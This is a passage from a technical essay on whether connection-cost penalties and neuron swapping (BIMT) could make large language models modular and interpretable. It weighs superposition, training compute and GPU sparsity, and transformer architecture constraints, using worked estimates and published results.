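The evidence from language models is too narrow to establish this argument. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the measurements concern the language-model head and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A connection cost would act mainly on the attention and MLP weights, which are outside the head. Loss also depends on more than width. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the losses of the Pythia models, extrapolated to the end of training, as the sum of a term that falls with width, a term that falls with depth and a constant. Modules would not change the depth. Weight decay also shrinks weights, and developers commonly train language models with it, but the models that Liu, Liu and Gore examined were still in strong superposition.

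### Counting directions

The clusterability study in the table above includes a more general argument about modules. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, start from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. It implies that a layer of n neurons has room for at least about

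N = exp(ε²·n / 8)

nearly perpendicular directions, where ε sets how much error is acceptable. Because n is in the exponent, adding neurons multiplies the number of directions. If the layer consists of k isolated modules with n₁ to n_k neurons, and each feature has to fit inside one module, the total is only a sum:

N = exp(ε²·n₁ / 8) + … + exp(ε²·n_k / 8)

Golechha and colleagues leave out the factor ε²/8 when they compare the two cases. Without it, splitting 4,096 neurons into 16 modules reduces the number of directions from about 10¹⁷⁷⁹ to about 10¹¹², which is still far more than any model could use. With the factor included and ε set to 0.5, the number falls from about 4 × 10⁵⁵ to about 48,000. That looks like a real shortage, because sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, often have room for millions of them.

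But the lemma guarantees only a minimum, and the true capacity can be much higher. Another standard estimate uses the probability that two random directions overlap by more than ε, and gives about exp(ε²·n/4) directions. At ε = 0.5, that is about 9 million per module, or 140 million in all. At ε = 0.3, it is only about 5,000 in all. The modules could therefore have ample room or far too little, depending on the tolerance ε, which has no obvious correct value. The limit also doesn't apply to a feature spread over several modules, provided each module can compute its own part.

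Golechha and colleagues present the smaller number of directions as an advantage because an interpretability tool has fewer to search. They make a similar argument about the number of linear pieces in the network's function, but acknowledge that this simplification "comes at the cost of expressivity".

### Adding up the interference

Even with enough directions, the model may read them inaccurately when many features are present at once. A rough calculation, not taken from any published study, shows when modules would make accurate reading harder.

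Suppose each feature has a random direction of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. The squared overlap between two such directions averages 1/d. Now suppose that a features are present, each with strength 1, and the model checks for another feature that is absent. The correct reading is 0, but each of the present features adds its overlap, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The squared error therefore averages

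interference = a / d

The table applies this to a model with 100 features present and a width of 4,096, which is typical of models with about 8 billion weights. It assumes that features in different modules don't interfere. The last column gives the chance that the absent feature reads above 0.5, which is half the reading for a feature that is present.

| Arrangement | Present features in the module | Dimensions | Interference | Typical error | Reads above 0.5 |
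|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modules | 100 (whole model) | 4,096 | 0.024 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 16 modules, features spread evenly | 6.25 on average | 256 | 0.024 | 0.16 | About 0.07% |
| 16 modules, half the features in one (figures for that module) | 50 | 256 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 13% |
| 16 modules, all the features in one (figures for that module) | 100 | 256 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 21% |

Modules don't increase interference if the features are spread evenly, because each module has a sixteenth of the dimensions and a sixteenth of the features. If all 100 features are in one module, interference there is 16 times as high, and the model incorrectly detects about one in five absent features.

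The average interference over all the features the model can represent is 0.024 in every row. When the features present in the text are all in one module, the other fifteen modules have no interference. But those fifteen represent features unrelated to the text, and the model needs the distinctions in the crowded module to predict the next token.

The result is awkward for interpretability because the better the modules match the subjects of texts, the closer the model comes to the bottom row of the table. A researcher who wants a module for legal text hopes that the features of a contract will sit together. A connection cost encourages this, since features that take part in the same computation need less wiring if they are close.

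Modules divided by function would be less of a problem. If one module handled grammar, another names and a third quotation marks, nearly every text would use all three, and its features would be spread fairly evenly across them. BIMT doesn't require modules to correspond to subjects, so a language model trained with it might divide by function.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) supports the idea that the number of features active at once matters more than the number stored. Using the same kind of toy model as Liu, Liu and Gore, it finds that the width needed to represent every feature grows in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. A module with a sixteenth of the layer's width can therefore work about as well as the whole layer if it has about a sixteenth as many active features.

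### When overlap helps

The calculation assumes random directions, which is probably too pessimistic for features that often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct word lists from Wikipedia. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, and the overlap often made the reconstruction more accurate. For example, "December" increased the reading for "Christmas", which helped because the two words tend to appear together.

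This arrangement was clearest when the model had few dimensions. With 200, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. A small module also has few dimensions, and a connection cost also shrinks weights, so a penalized language model might arrange its features similarly. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that features active mainly on mathematics and code already cluster together in the activation space of an existing language model.

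Helpful overlap makes "Christmas" easier to guess from "December", but it doesn't help distinguish December from November, and predicting text requires many such fine distinctions. Subject modules also remove a way to save space with little interference. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that some overlapping features rarely or never occur in the same input. In an ordinary model, a feature for French cooking can share a direction with one for tax law, since few texts involve both. If cooking and law have separate modules, each feature has to fit among others that are often present at the same time.

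### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) is the closest test of what happens when language models are restricted to few connections. It describes transformers in which nearly all weights are exactly zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, which leaves little room to spread one concept over many neurons or to use one neuron for many concepts.

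Most of their models had 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and were trained on Python code generated by other language models. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and lowers the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Activations are also limited, so that about 1 in 4 can be nonzero.

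Gao and colleagues measured interpretability with 20 simple coding tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They froze every other part of the model at its average activation, so that it carried no information about the input. At equal loss on the training data, the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models, which have no limit on how many weights can be nonzero.

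The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions. This fits the superposition argument, since the extra width lets features share neurons less. It also suggests that a larger model may have room for more structure than a small one. But Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Even their sparse models still spread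 some concepts over several neurons, especially in harder tasks, and they suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful.

They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They conclude that the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

This figure is weaker evidence about superposition than it seems, because much of the overhead comes from computing with zeros, which current hardware can't skip efficiently, and only part of it from lost ability. The training code still stores the zeros and multiplies by them, so a model in which 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero does about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. An overhead of 100 to 1,000 times is therefore roughly what one would expect if each remaining weight were at least as useful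 as a weight in a dense model.

Work in 2026 examined such models more closely, but the models were not much larger. A February replication, *weak sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, used three tasks involving ordinary English. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. However, the search could also find circuits that didn't reflect how the model worked. For example, it found a circuit of about 30 nodes (individual neurons or channels) that performed a nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy. The paper attributes this to the search procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

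Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than circuits. They removed single weights, had a language model describe the contexts in which each one mattered, and tested the descriptions on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed a strict version of the test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

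In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. They trained 35 small transformers on children's stories, varying the number of MLP neurons and how many could be active for each token. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP could be active at once. A language model described what activated these neurons, and its descriptions predicted their activity on new text with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%.

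The ordinary model had an eighth as many MLP neurons, so forcing neurons to specialize cost an eightfold increase in MLP width. Across all 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss as

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. These are tiny models of very simple text, but they show that extra width can make up for much less superposition at a price far below 100 times the computation.

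### What a softer penalty could keep

The weight-sparse results probably overstate the harm a connection cost would do. Sixteen isolated modules of equal size keep one weight in 16, about 60 times the share OpenAI's sparsest models keep. A connection cost doesn't even require isolation, since long connections can survive if they help prediction enough.

The harm also has a simple mathematical limit. Let L(w) be the prediction loss of a network with weights w, and C(w) its connection cost. Let w₀ be the weights with the lowest prediction loss, and w₁ the weights with the lowest total loss at penalty strength λ. Since no weights have a lower total loss than w₁,

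L(w₁) + λ·C(w₁) ≤ L(w₀) + λ·C(w₀)

Rearranging gives

L(w₁) − L(w₀) ≤ λ·(C(w₀) − C(w₁))

If training finds the best weights both with and without the penalty, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee, the increase in prediction loss can't be larger than λ times the reduction in connection cost. A researcher can then make the increase as small as desired by lowering λ. So superposition could make the method useless only if modules never appear until the penalty is strong enough to make predictions much worse.

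No one has measured where that point lies for a language model, and TopoLM's loss gap doesn't help much in estimating it. Golechha and colleagues somewhat increased clusterability in GPT-2 without hurting performance, but their modular version of Gemma performed worse than the ordinary one.

Gao and colleagues also tried replacing their hard cutoff with a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, but on a toy language task this gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. However, that experiment compared the two methods at the same sparsity, and a connection cost might produce useful modules with many more nonzero weights.

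The superposition argument also implies a pattern across model sizes that doesn't fit the gap in the evidence very well. Toy networks should be almost unharmed, because they have few features to crowd together, and small language models should be harmed most. In larger models, the harm should shrink as width increases, provided the number of modules stays the same and the number of active features grows more slowly than the width. For example, if all 100 active features are in one of 16 modules, widening the model from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions reduces the interference from 0.39 to about 0.10.

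If that is right, the harm should already be visible in a model that is as small as TopoLM and takes as little compute to train. Superposition could explain disappointing results from such an experiment, but it doesn't explain why no one has published one, unless the penalty itself greatly increases the compute needed for training.

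## The second explanation: penalties and neuron swaps cost too much computation

Training a large language model can cost many millions of dollars, so a method that made training several times slower would probably never get a full-scale test. Researchers who have worked with BIMT regard neuron swaps as its computationally demanding part. Liu and colleagues call them "somewhat expensive" because one round takes O(nkL) computations, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons in a layer (n), the number the algorithm tries to move in each layer (k) and the number of layers (L). BIMT therefore makes swaps only at intervals.

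Golechha and colleagues also say that swapping neurons takes a lot of computation. Their clusterability loss assigns neurons to modules in advance, so it needs no swaps. Computing the loss takes O(n²) time for an n × n weight matrix, which is a fixed number of operations per weight. They list this ease of computation among the loss's advantages, but they don't say they left out swaps to save computation.

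Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured memory use and training time for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and compared five kinds of training: no regularization, L1 alone, L1 with distances, L1 with swaps, and full BIMT. Most of the extra memory and time came from the swaps, although Nainani had expected the stored coordinates and distance calculations to add to both. Networks trained with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory and took far longer to train.

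### Counting the operations

The amount of computation needed in a small network is a poor guide to the amount needed in a large one, because the two parts of the calculation grow at different rates. The following figures are a rough estimate, not a published measurement, for a transformer with 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions and 32,768 neurons in each MLP. Its attention and MLP matrices hold about 64 billion weights.

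Training takes about 6 operations per weight for every token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to calculate the gradients. A training step that processes 4 million tokens therefore takes about 24 million operations per weight, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for the whole model.

The penalty adds about 5 operations per weight per step, however many tokens the step processes. The computer subtracts one neuron's coordinate from the other's, takes the absolute value, adds the spacing between layers, multiplies by λ or −λ depending on the sign of the weight, and adds the result to the gradient. This increases the step's arithmetic by about 2 parts in 10 million. The processor must also fetch each weight from memory, but it already does that once per step to update the weight.

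With k = 30, the swap algorithm considers 32,768 × 30 × 80, or about 79 million, candidate swaps of MLP neurons. O(nkL) counts only these candidates. To evaluate each one, the algorithm must recalculate the cost of every connection to the two neurons. Each neuron has 8,192 incoming and 8,192 outgoing weights, so a candidate swap involves 32,768 weights. If each weight takes three operations (subtracting the old length from the new one, multiplying by the weight's size and adding the result to a total), a full pass takes about 8 × 10¹² operations.

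That is roughly 100,000 times the number of candidates, but only 1/200,000 of the arithmetic in one training step. Since BIMT makes one pass every 200 steps, these swaps increase the total arithmetic of training by about 1 part in 40 million.

The residual stream would need swaps too. All the layers share its 8,192 positions, so moving one changes the lengths of about 8 million connections. A pass of swaps over the stream takes another 1.2 × 10¹³ operations.

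| Calculation | Operations each time | How often | Share of training arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training step | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | Every step | – |
| Connection-cost penalty | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | Every step | 1 part in 5 million |
| MLP swaps, k = 30 | 7.7 × 10¹² | Every 200 steps | 1 part in 40 million |
| Residual-stream swaps, k = 30 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | Every 200 steps | 1 part in 27 million |
| MLP swaps, k = 8,192 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | Every 200 steps | 1 part in 150,000 |
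| MLP swaps, k = 32,768 | 8.4 × 10¹⁵ | Every 200 steps | 1 part in 37,000 |

The last two rows matter because 30 neurons may be too few for a large model. In BIMT's toy transformer, 30 was nearly the whole width of the residual stream, but it is less than 0.1% of an MLP layer with 32,768 neurons. But even if the algorithm tried to move every MLP neuron, the swaps would add only about 0.003% to the arithmetic.

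This result does not depend on the exact size of the model. Let m be the width of the residual stream, 4m the width of the MLP and T the number of tokens per step. In each layer, the algorithm considers 4m·k swaps, each involving 4m weights, at three operations per weight. An ordinary training step uses 12m² weights per layer, at 6T operations per weight. The ratio is

(3 · 4m·k · 4m) / (6T · 12m²) = 2k / 3T

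Width and depth cancel out of the ratio of swap compute to training compute. For a fixed k, this ratio doesn't grow with model size, and it falls with more tokens per step.

The same reasoning suggests that arithmetic was not the main cause of the slowdown Nainani measured. In a plain network with layers of equal width, a swap pass takes about 2k/B times as much arithmetic as a training step, where B is the number of examples per step. With k = 30 and only 100 examples per step, that is about 60% of a training step, or 0.3% per step when spread over 200 steps. The slowdown was much larger, so it probably came from how the program carried out the swaps. For example, a program that tries thousands of swaps one after another can leave most of the processor idle.

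### Obstacles the count leaves out

The same problem could be much worse in a large training run, where one slow calculation can keep thousands of processors waiting. Suppose the model trains on 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors (GPUs), each performing 400 trillion operations per second. A training step then takes about one second, and 200 steps take about three minutes. With k = 30, the algorithm searches for the best swap 2,400 times, once for each of 30 neurons in 80 layers. If each search takes a millisecond and the rest of the system waits, the pass adds 2.4 seconds, or a little over 1%. If the algorithm instead tries to move every MLP neuron, it makes 2.6 million searches, which at a millisecond each take 44 minutes for every three minutes of training.

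A different implementation could avoid most of this delay. Neurons in the same MLP layer don't connect to each other, so as long as the residual stream's positions stay fixed, the penalty for placing a neuron at a given position depends only on that neuron's own weights. A single matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very efficiently, can calculate the penalty for every neuron at every position. This takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for all 80 layers.

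The algorithm can then use the resulting table to look up how much any swap would reduce the connection cost. It could also rearrange a whole layer at once, because finding the arrangement with the lowest connection cost is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, which standard algorithms can solve. A table for one layer takes about 4 gigabytes, and different GPUs can process different layers at the same time.

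Swapping neurons is also harder in large models because their weights don't fit on one GPU. The two neurons may be on different GPUs, so their weights would have to be sent between them, along with the optimizer's records for those weights. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. If the weights moved without these averages, Adam would update each one using another weight's averages.

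Swapping neurons moves a manageable amount of data. Two MLP neurons have 32,768 weights, and at about 14 bytes per weight, including Adam's averages, a swap moves less than half a megabyte. A pass of 2,400 swaps moves about 1.1 gigabytes. Training can also leave the weights in place and exchange the two neurons' coordinates instead, which has the same effect on the connection cost.

The Adam optimizer divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradient includes the penalty, Adam rescales the penalty too, which partly cancels the effect of distance.

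Suppose two connections have lengths 1 and 4, and their prediction gradients fluctuate around zero with a typical size of λ. The penalty should pull the longer connection toward zero four times as hard, but after Adam's rescaling it pulls only about 1.4 times as hard. If the weights have almost no prediction gradient, long and short connections shrink at the same speed.

Adam's rescaling did not stop modules from forming in the BIMT experiments. Rescaling mainly changes how quickly weights shrink. A small network can train until its weights settle, but a language model may stop training long before that. Developers can apply the penalty separately after Adam's update, as they commonly do with weight decay. This restores the four-to-one ratio, but training then no longer exactly minimizes the sum of the prediction loss and the connection cost.

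Finding good settings could take far more computation than the penalty or the swaps. The highest λ that Liu and colleagues used varied a hundredfold between tasks, from 0.01 for the formulas to 0.3 for the transformer and the digits and 1 for modular addition. A researcher also has to choose A, the width of the layout. Testing five values of λ with each of four values of A takes 20 training runs.

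Twenty full-size runs would take too much computation, and researchers normally tune such settings on small models instead. A run the size of TopoLM's takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, so 20 take about 1.5 × 10²⁰. Training the 64-billion-weight model on 20 tokens per weight takes about 5 × 10²³ operations, and the small runs would add about 0.03% to that.

The best settings for a small model may not suit a large one. If starting weights shrink with the square root of the width, as is common, widening a model from 768 to 8,192 dimensions makes the sum of absolute weights in each matrix about 35 times as large. The prediction loss doesn't grow with it, so λ has to change, but no one has worked out how for a language model.

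### Why zeros save so little time

Even with these obstacles, a single small experiment would not need much computation. TopoLM needed only four GPUs, and a connection-cost penalty should lengthen the training of a model that size only slightly. Computation becomes a larger problem when a penalized model has to compete with an ordinary one. If the penalty shrinks 90% of the weights to almost zero, the model may predict only as well as an ordinary model a tenth of its size, but a GPU will usually still spend as much time on it as on a model of the same size in which every weight matters.

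The reason is that an H100 GPU does most of its arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Gao and colleagues describe how efficient programs copy blocks of neighboring weights into fast on-chip memory and pass them to the Tensor Cores, which handle blocks of up to 128 × 256. Skipping individual zeros interrupts this process. The H100's other arithmetic units can skip them, but they perform only about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores.

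On those figures, skipping zeros could save time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that doing so on the slower units saved time only below 1%. Skipping whole blocks doesn't help either when the nonzero weights are scattered. Even if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 × 256 contains about 33 nonzero weights on average, so almost no block is empty.

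Special hardware offers only limited help. Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have supported a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. The chip stores the nonzero weights and their positions, and skips the rest. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) reports that this nearly doubles the speed. It also notes that common storage formats for sparse matrices work poorly at such moderate sparsity. If half the weights are zero and each remaining two-byte weight needs a two-byte position index, the matrix takes up as much memory as before.

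The 2:4 pattern speeds up training less than it speeds up prediction. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the groups of four have to run in the direction in which the hardware adds up the products. During prediction, the hardware adds across a neuron's inputs. When gradients flow backward, it uses the transposed matrix and adds in the other direction, where a group of four may contain no zeros. Gao and colleagues tried the 2:4 pattern and generally got less than the theoretical twofold speedup.

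Gao and colleagues' training procedure also has to calculate a gradient for every weight, including those at zero, to find which should become nonzero. These gradients take 2 of the 6 operations per weight per token, so even if sparsity eliminated the other 4, training would be at most three times faster. Adam keeps running averages for every weight, and when they tried to keep only the most important averages, the model learned noticeably worse.

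A connection cost would have the same difficulty while long connections could still grow back. It would avoid the step of selecting the largest weights and activations, which takes considerable time in Gao and colleagues' method. But gradient descent seldom makes a penalized weight exactly zero. Liu and colleagues drew every weight in their diagrams, and many connections seemed to be missing only because the lines were too thin to see. A researcher would have to remove the smallest weights before the penalty could save any computation.

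BIMT may make that step easier. On a small regression problem, Liu and colleagues set all parameters below a threshold to zero and gradually raised the threshold. Networks trained with a distance penalty, with or without swaps, had a better trade-off between test loss and the number of remaining parameters than networks trained with L1 alone.

Recent software for sparse models mostly addresses other parts of the problem. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU programs for training and prediction that use zeros in the MLP activations. The programs skip neurons that are inactive for a particular token, but they still store dense weight matrices. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) handles scattered zeros in the weights, but only for running a trained model.

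Gao and colleagues don't expect scattered sparsity ever to match the efficiency of dense matrices, even on hardware built for it. Such a chip would need extra space for wires to send each weight to the right place, whereas a dense design moves weights in regular blocks. They still believe the problems they list are tractable, and say they chose quick experiments over the long engineering effort needed to solve them.

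### Whether locality could do better

A connection cost might leave a pattern of zeros that a GPU can exploit more easily than the pattern left by ordinary sparsity. If the neurons in each layer sit in a row and the surviving connections are short, the nonzero weights lie close to the diagonal of the weight matrix, and the GPU can skip the blocks far from it.

For example, if a matrix has 8,192 rows and columns and every connection joins neurons no more than 256 positions apart, about 6% of the weights remain. When the matrix is divided into blocks of 128 × 128, only 314 of the 4,096 blocks contain nonzero weights, so the GPU can skip the other 92%. If the same number of nonzero weights were scattered at random, the GPU could skip essentially none of the blocks.

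*Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) tests a related pattern, in which the nonzero weights lie along selected diagonals. Its method, DynaDiag, reorders the rows and columns to gather these weights into dense blocks for the Tensor Cores. In an image transformer with 90% of the weights in the affected layers set to zero, the reordering made training significantly faster than working with the diagonals directly, with no significant difference in accuracy. The speed gain faded when fewer than half the weights were zero, and below 20% the method was sometimes slower than ordinary multiplication.

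A rigid pattern can leave out weights that the model needs. *SHUFFLESPARSE* (2025) reduces this problem by learning to reorder a layer's units to better suit a fixed pattern. This reordering resembles neuron swapping. With 95% of the weights at zero, reordering raised DynaDiag's accuracy from 69.54% to 70.12%. It also improved structured methods in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Methods that could place their nonzero weights anywhere still performed best.

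Unlike these fixed patterns, a connection cost allows a long connection if it improves prediction enough. Even a few such connections could prevent the GPU from skipping blocks. In the example above, if 1 in 1,000 of the weights far from the diagonal survives, each distant block contains about 16 of them, and the GPU can no longer skip any block. A program could store the distant weights separately and process them on the slower units, which work well at such low densities. At the H100's peak speeds, the blocks near the diagonal would take about 8% of the time of a dense multiplication, and the distant weights another 2%. Real programs would be slower because fetching scattered weights takes extra time.

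Saving computation during training would also require deciding when to remove long connections. If training removes them permanently at the start, it can skip their gradients as well as their multiplications, but the penalty then becomes a hard limit like Topoformer's. If training keeps them for the first half to learn which ones are useful, it can save at most half the computation. A finished model could use the block structure to save computation every time it ran if the penalty had left enough blocks empty, but no one has measured how many it would leave empty in a language model.

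## The third explanation: transformers do not fit a spatial layout

A transformer mixes information in two ways, and a connection cost affects only one of them. A common objection to locality in transformers is based on the other, the mixing between tokens. Attention lets each token draw on every earlier token, so it may seem that nothing in the network could stay local.

Attention mixes information across token positions. The last token of a 1,000-token text can draw on all 999 tokens before it, in proportions the model computes anew for each text. The same weight matrices process every token, and no trained weight belongs to a particular pair of tokens. The connection cost is therefore the same whether a pronoun picks up information from a name three tokens back or three thousand. The layout assigns positions to neurons, not tokens, so a penalty on weights does not discourage this mixing.

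The weight matrices mix information across neurons. In a model whose residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, or channels, each entry of a query can draw on all 8,192. A connection-cost penalty applies to each of these connections and is larger for longer ones.

Between the matrices, attention mostly keeps the neurons separate. Entry 5 of a query multiplies only entry 5 of a key, and entry 5 of the result combines only entry 5 of the tokens' values. The exception is the attention score, which sums the products across a head and determines how much of each token's whole value vector to use. Any query entry can therefore influence any value entry in the same head without a connection that could be penalized. In a head with 128 entries, this unpenalized influence reaches 128 neurons rather than the whole layer.

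### What BIMT charges for in a transformer

Liu and colleagues apply the penalty to any parameter matrix that multiplies a vector. They leave the softmax and the query-key product unchanged because neither has trainable parameters.

| Part of the transformer | What it joins | Charged? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Inputs to residual channels | Yes |
| Query, key and value matrices | Residual channels to the entries of a head | Yes |
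| Query-key product and softmax | Matching query and key entries; tokens to tokens | No |
| Attention output matrix | Entries of a head to residual channels | Yes |
| MLP matrices | Residual channels to MLP neurons, and back | Yes |
| Skip connection | Each residual channel to itself, one layer later | No |
| LayerNorm | Every residual channel to every other | Removed from the model |
| Unembedding | Residual channels to outputs | Yes |

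In the small transformer trained with the penalty, several neurons carried information about the hidden multiplier the model had to infer, but none determined it perfectly on its own. The penalty therefore didn't confine even this one number to a single neuron. The experiment provides little evidence about whether modules can form in a transformer, because the task of inferring one number and multiplying by it has few parts that separate modules could handle.

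### Moving neurons within attention

BIMT depends on swapping neurons without changing what the network computes, and attention restricts which swaps are possible. If two query entries swap, the matching key entries must swap too. An entry can't move to another head, because each head computes a score from its own entries and the move would change both heads' scores. Liu and colleagues therefore allow swaps only between neurons in the same head, or between two whole heads in the same layer.

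These rules are less restrictive than they sound. If a layer has 64 heads in a row, each head covers 1/64 of the row and can move as a whole to wherever its connections are shortest. The rules significantly restrict only a head that has to read from channels at opposite ends of the layout.

Attention heads can also be rewritten in ways that MLP neurons cannot without changing what the model computes. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes all the weight changes it finds that preserve a standard transformer's function. Within each head, the queries can undergo any invertible linear change if the keys undergo a compensating one, and the same is true of the values and the output matrix. Gradient descent can therefore reorder a head's existing entries and also search for new ones that each read from a few neighboring channels.

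Most current designs remove much of this freedom. Rotary position embedding, a common way to encode the distance between tokens, groups the entries of each query and key into pairs. It treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that the only harmless changes left are rotating or rescaling each pair separately. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that no others exist, apart from reordering whole heads and changing the values.

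Two pairs of entries can't swap positions because they rotate at different speeds. Within a pair, a quarter turn swaps the two entries and flips the sign of one, but the sign flip doesn't affect a connection-cost penalty. So a query entry that could once occupy any of 128 positions in its head can now occupy only two.

Many models also save memory by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. Meta's Llama-2-70B has 64 query heads per layer but 8 key heads, each with 128 entries. The query heads that share a key head have to change together. Without rotary positions or sharing, the harmless changes to the queries and keys in a layer of that shape would have 1,048,576 adjustable numbers (64 × 128²). Sharing cuts this to 131,072, and Morrow's formula gives 1,024 once rotary positions are added.

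*GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for harmless changes that make a model easier to store at low precision. It ignores the queries and keys because they have so little freedom left, but it uses the freedom in the values, which rotary positions don't affect.

Whole heads can still move. Query heads can trade places within a group of eight, and groups can trade places if their key and value heads move with them. This leaves about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible arrangements, down from about 10⁸⁹ without these restrictions.

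All these limits apply to moving weights, but swapping neurons' coordinates in the layout leaves the network's function unchanged, whatever its architecture. The layout can therefore swap the positions of two rotary pairs that can't be swapped in the matrix.

With movable coordinates, a head's entries are best kept together because they influence one another without penalty, so scattering them would let information cross the layout without penalty too. The same reasoning suggests keeping query heads beside the key head they share. In Llama-2-70B, such a group would take up 1,024 positions, an eighth of the row, so the layout would be coarse.

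Other projects avoided the problem by changing the heads. Binhuraib and colleagues gave Topoformer a single head per layer because the arrangement of several heads would not have been topographic. Gao and colleagues instead used heads with only 16 entries in most of their weight-sparse models. They had the impression that each small head was more likely to have a single meaning, but small heads use the hardware less efficiently. Small heads would also suit a connection cost, because free influence would reach only 16 neurons. Most of these models had no position embeddings, which made little difference to the loss, but they read at most 256 tokens at a time, so the result may not hold for models that read long documents.

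### One ordering for every layer

The residual stream is a more serious constraint. Each layer of a plain network can arrange its neurons independently, but every layer of a transformer reads from the same channels and adds its results to them. Liu and colleagues therefore had to use one ordering of the channels throughout the model.

In a model with 80 layers, 8,192 channels and 32,768 neurons in each MLP, each layer's MLP neurons can be ordered independently, but all layers share one ordering of the channels. Although channels are about 0.3% of these units, every connection BIMT penalizes has a channel at one end.

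A small example shows how layers can conflict. Four channels, c1 to c4, sit at positions 1 to 4. In layer 1, one neuron combines c1 with c2 and another combines c3 with c4, with weights of size 2. In layer 2, one neuron combines c1 with c3 and another combines c2 with c4, with weights of size 1. The length of a connection is the horizontal distance plus 1. The table shows the effect of swapping c2 and c3 while the MLP neurons stay where they are.

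| Connection | Size of weight | Length before | Cost before | Length after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron at 1 – c1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 1, neuron at 1 – c2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Layer 1, neuron at 3 – c3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Layer 1, neuron at 3 – c4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Layer 1 total** | | | **12** | | **16** |
| Layer 2, neuron at 1 – c1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
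| Layer 2, neuron at 1 – c3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 2, neuron at 4 – c2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 2, neuron at 4 – c4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Layer 2 total** | | | **8** | | **6** |
| **Both layers** | | | **20** | | **22** |

The swap reduces the total by 2 in layer 2 but adds 4 in layer 1, so the algorithm rejects it. If each layer could have its own ordering, the total would be 18. With a shared ordering, it is at least 20.

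The conflict arises partly because a channel on a line has only two neighbors. If the four channels sit at the corners of a square, with c1 and c2 on one side and c3 and c4 on the other, every pair that a neuron combines is adjacent, and the cost falls to 18. BIMT works in any number of dimensions, and Liu and colleagues used three for handwritten digits. A grid would reduce the conflicts in a language model but probably not eliminate them, because 80 layers can group the channels in far more ways than any grid can accommodate.

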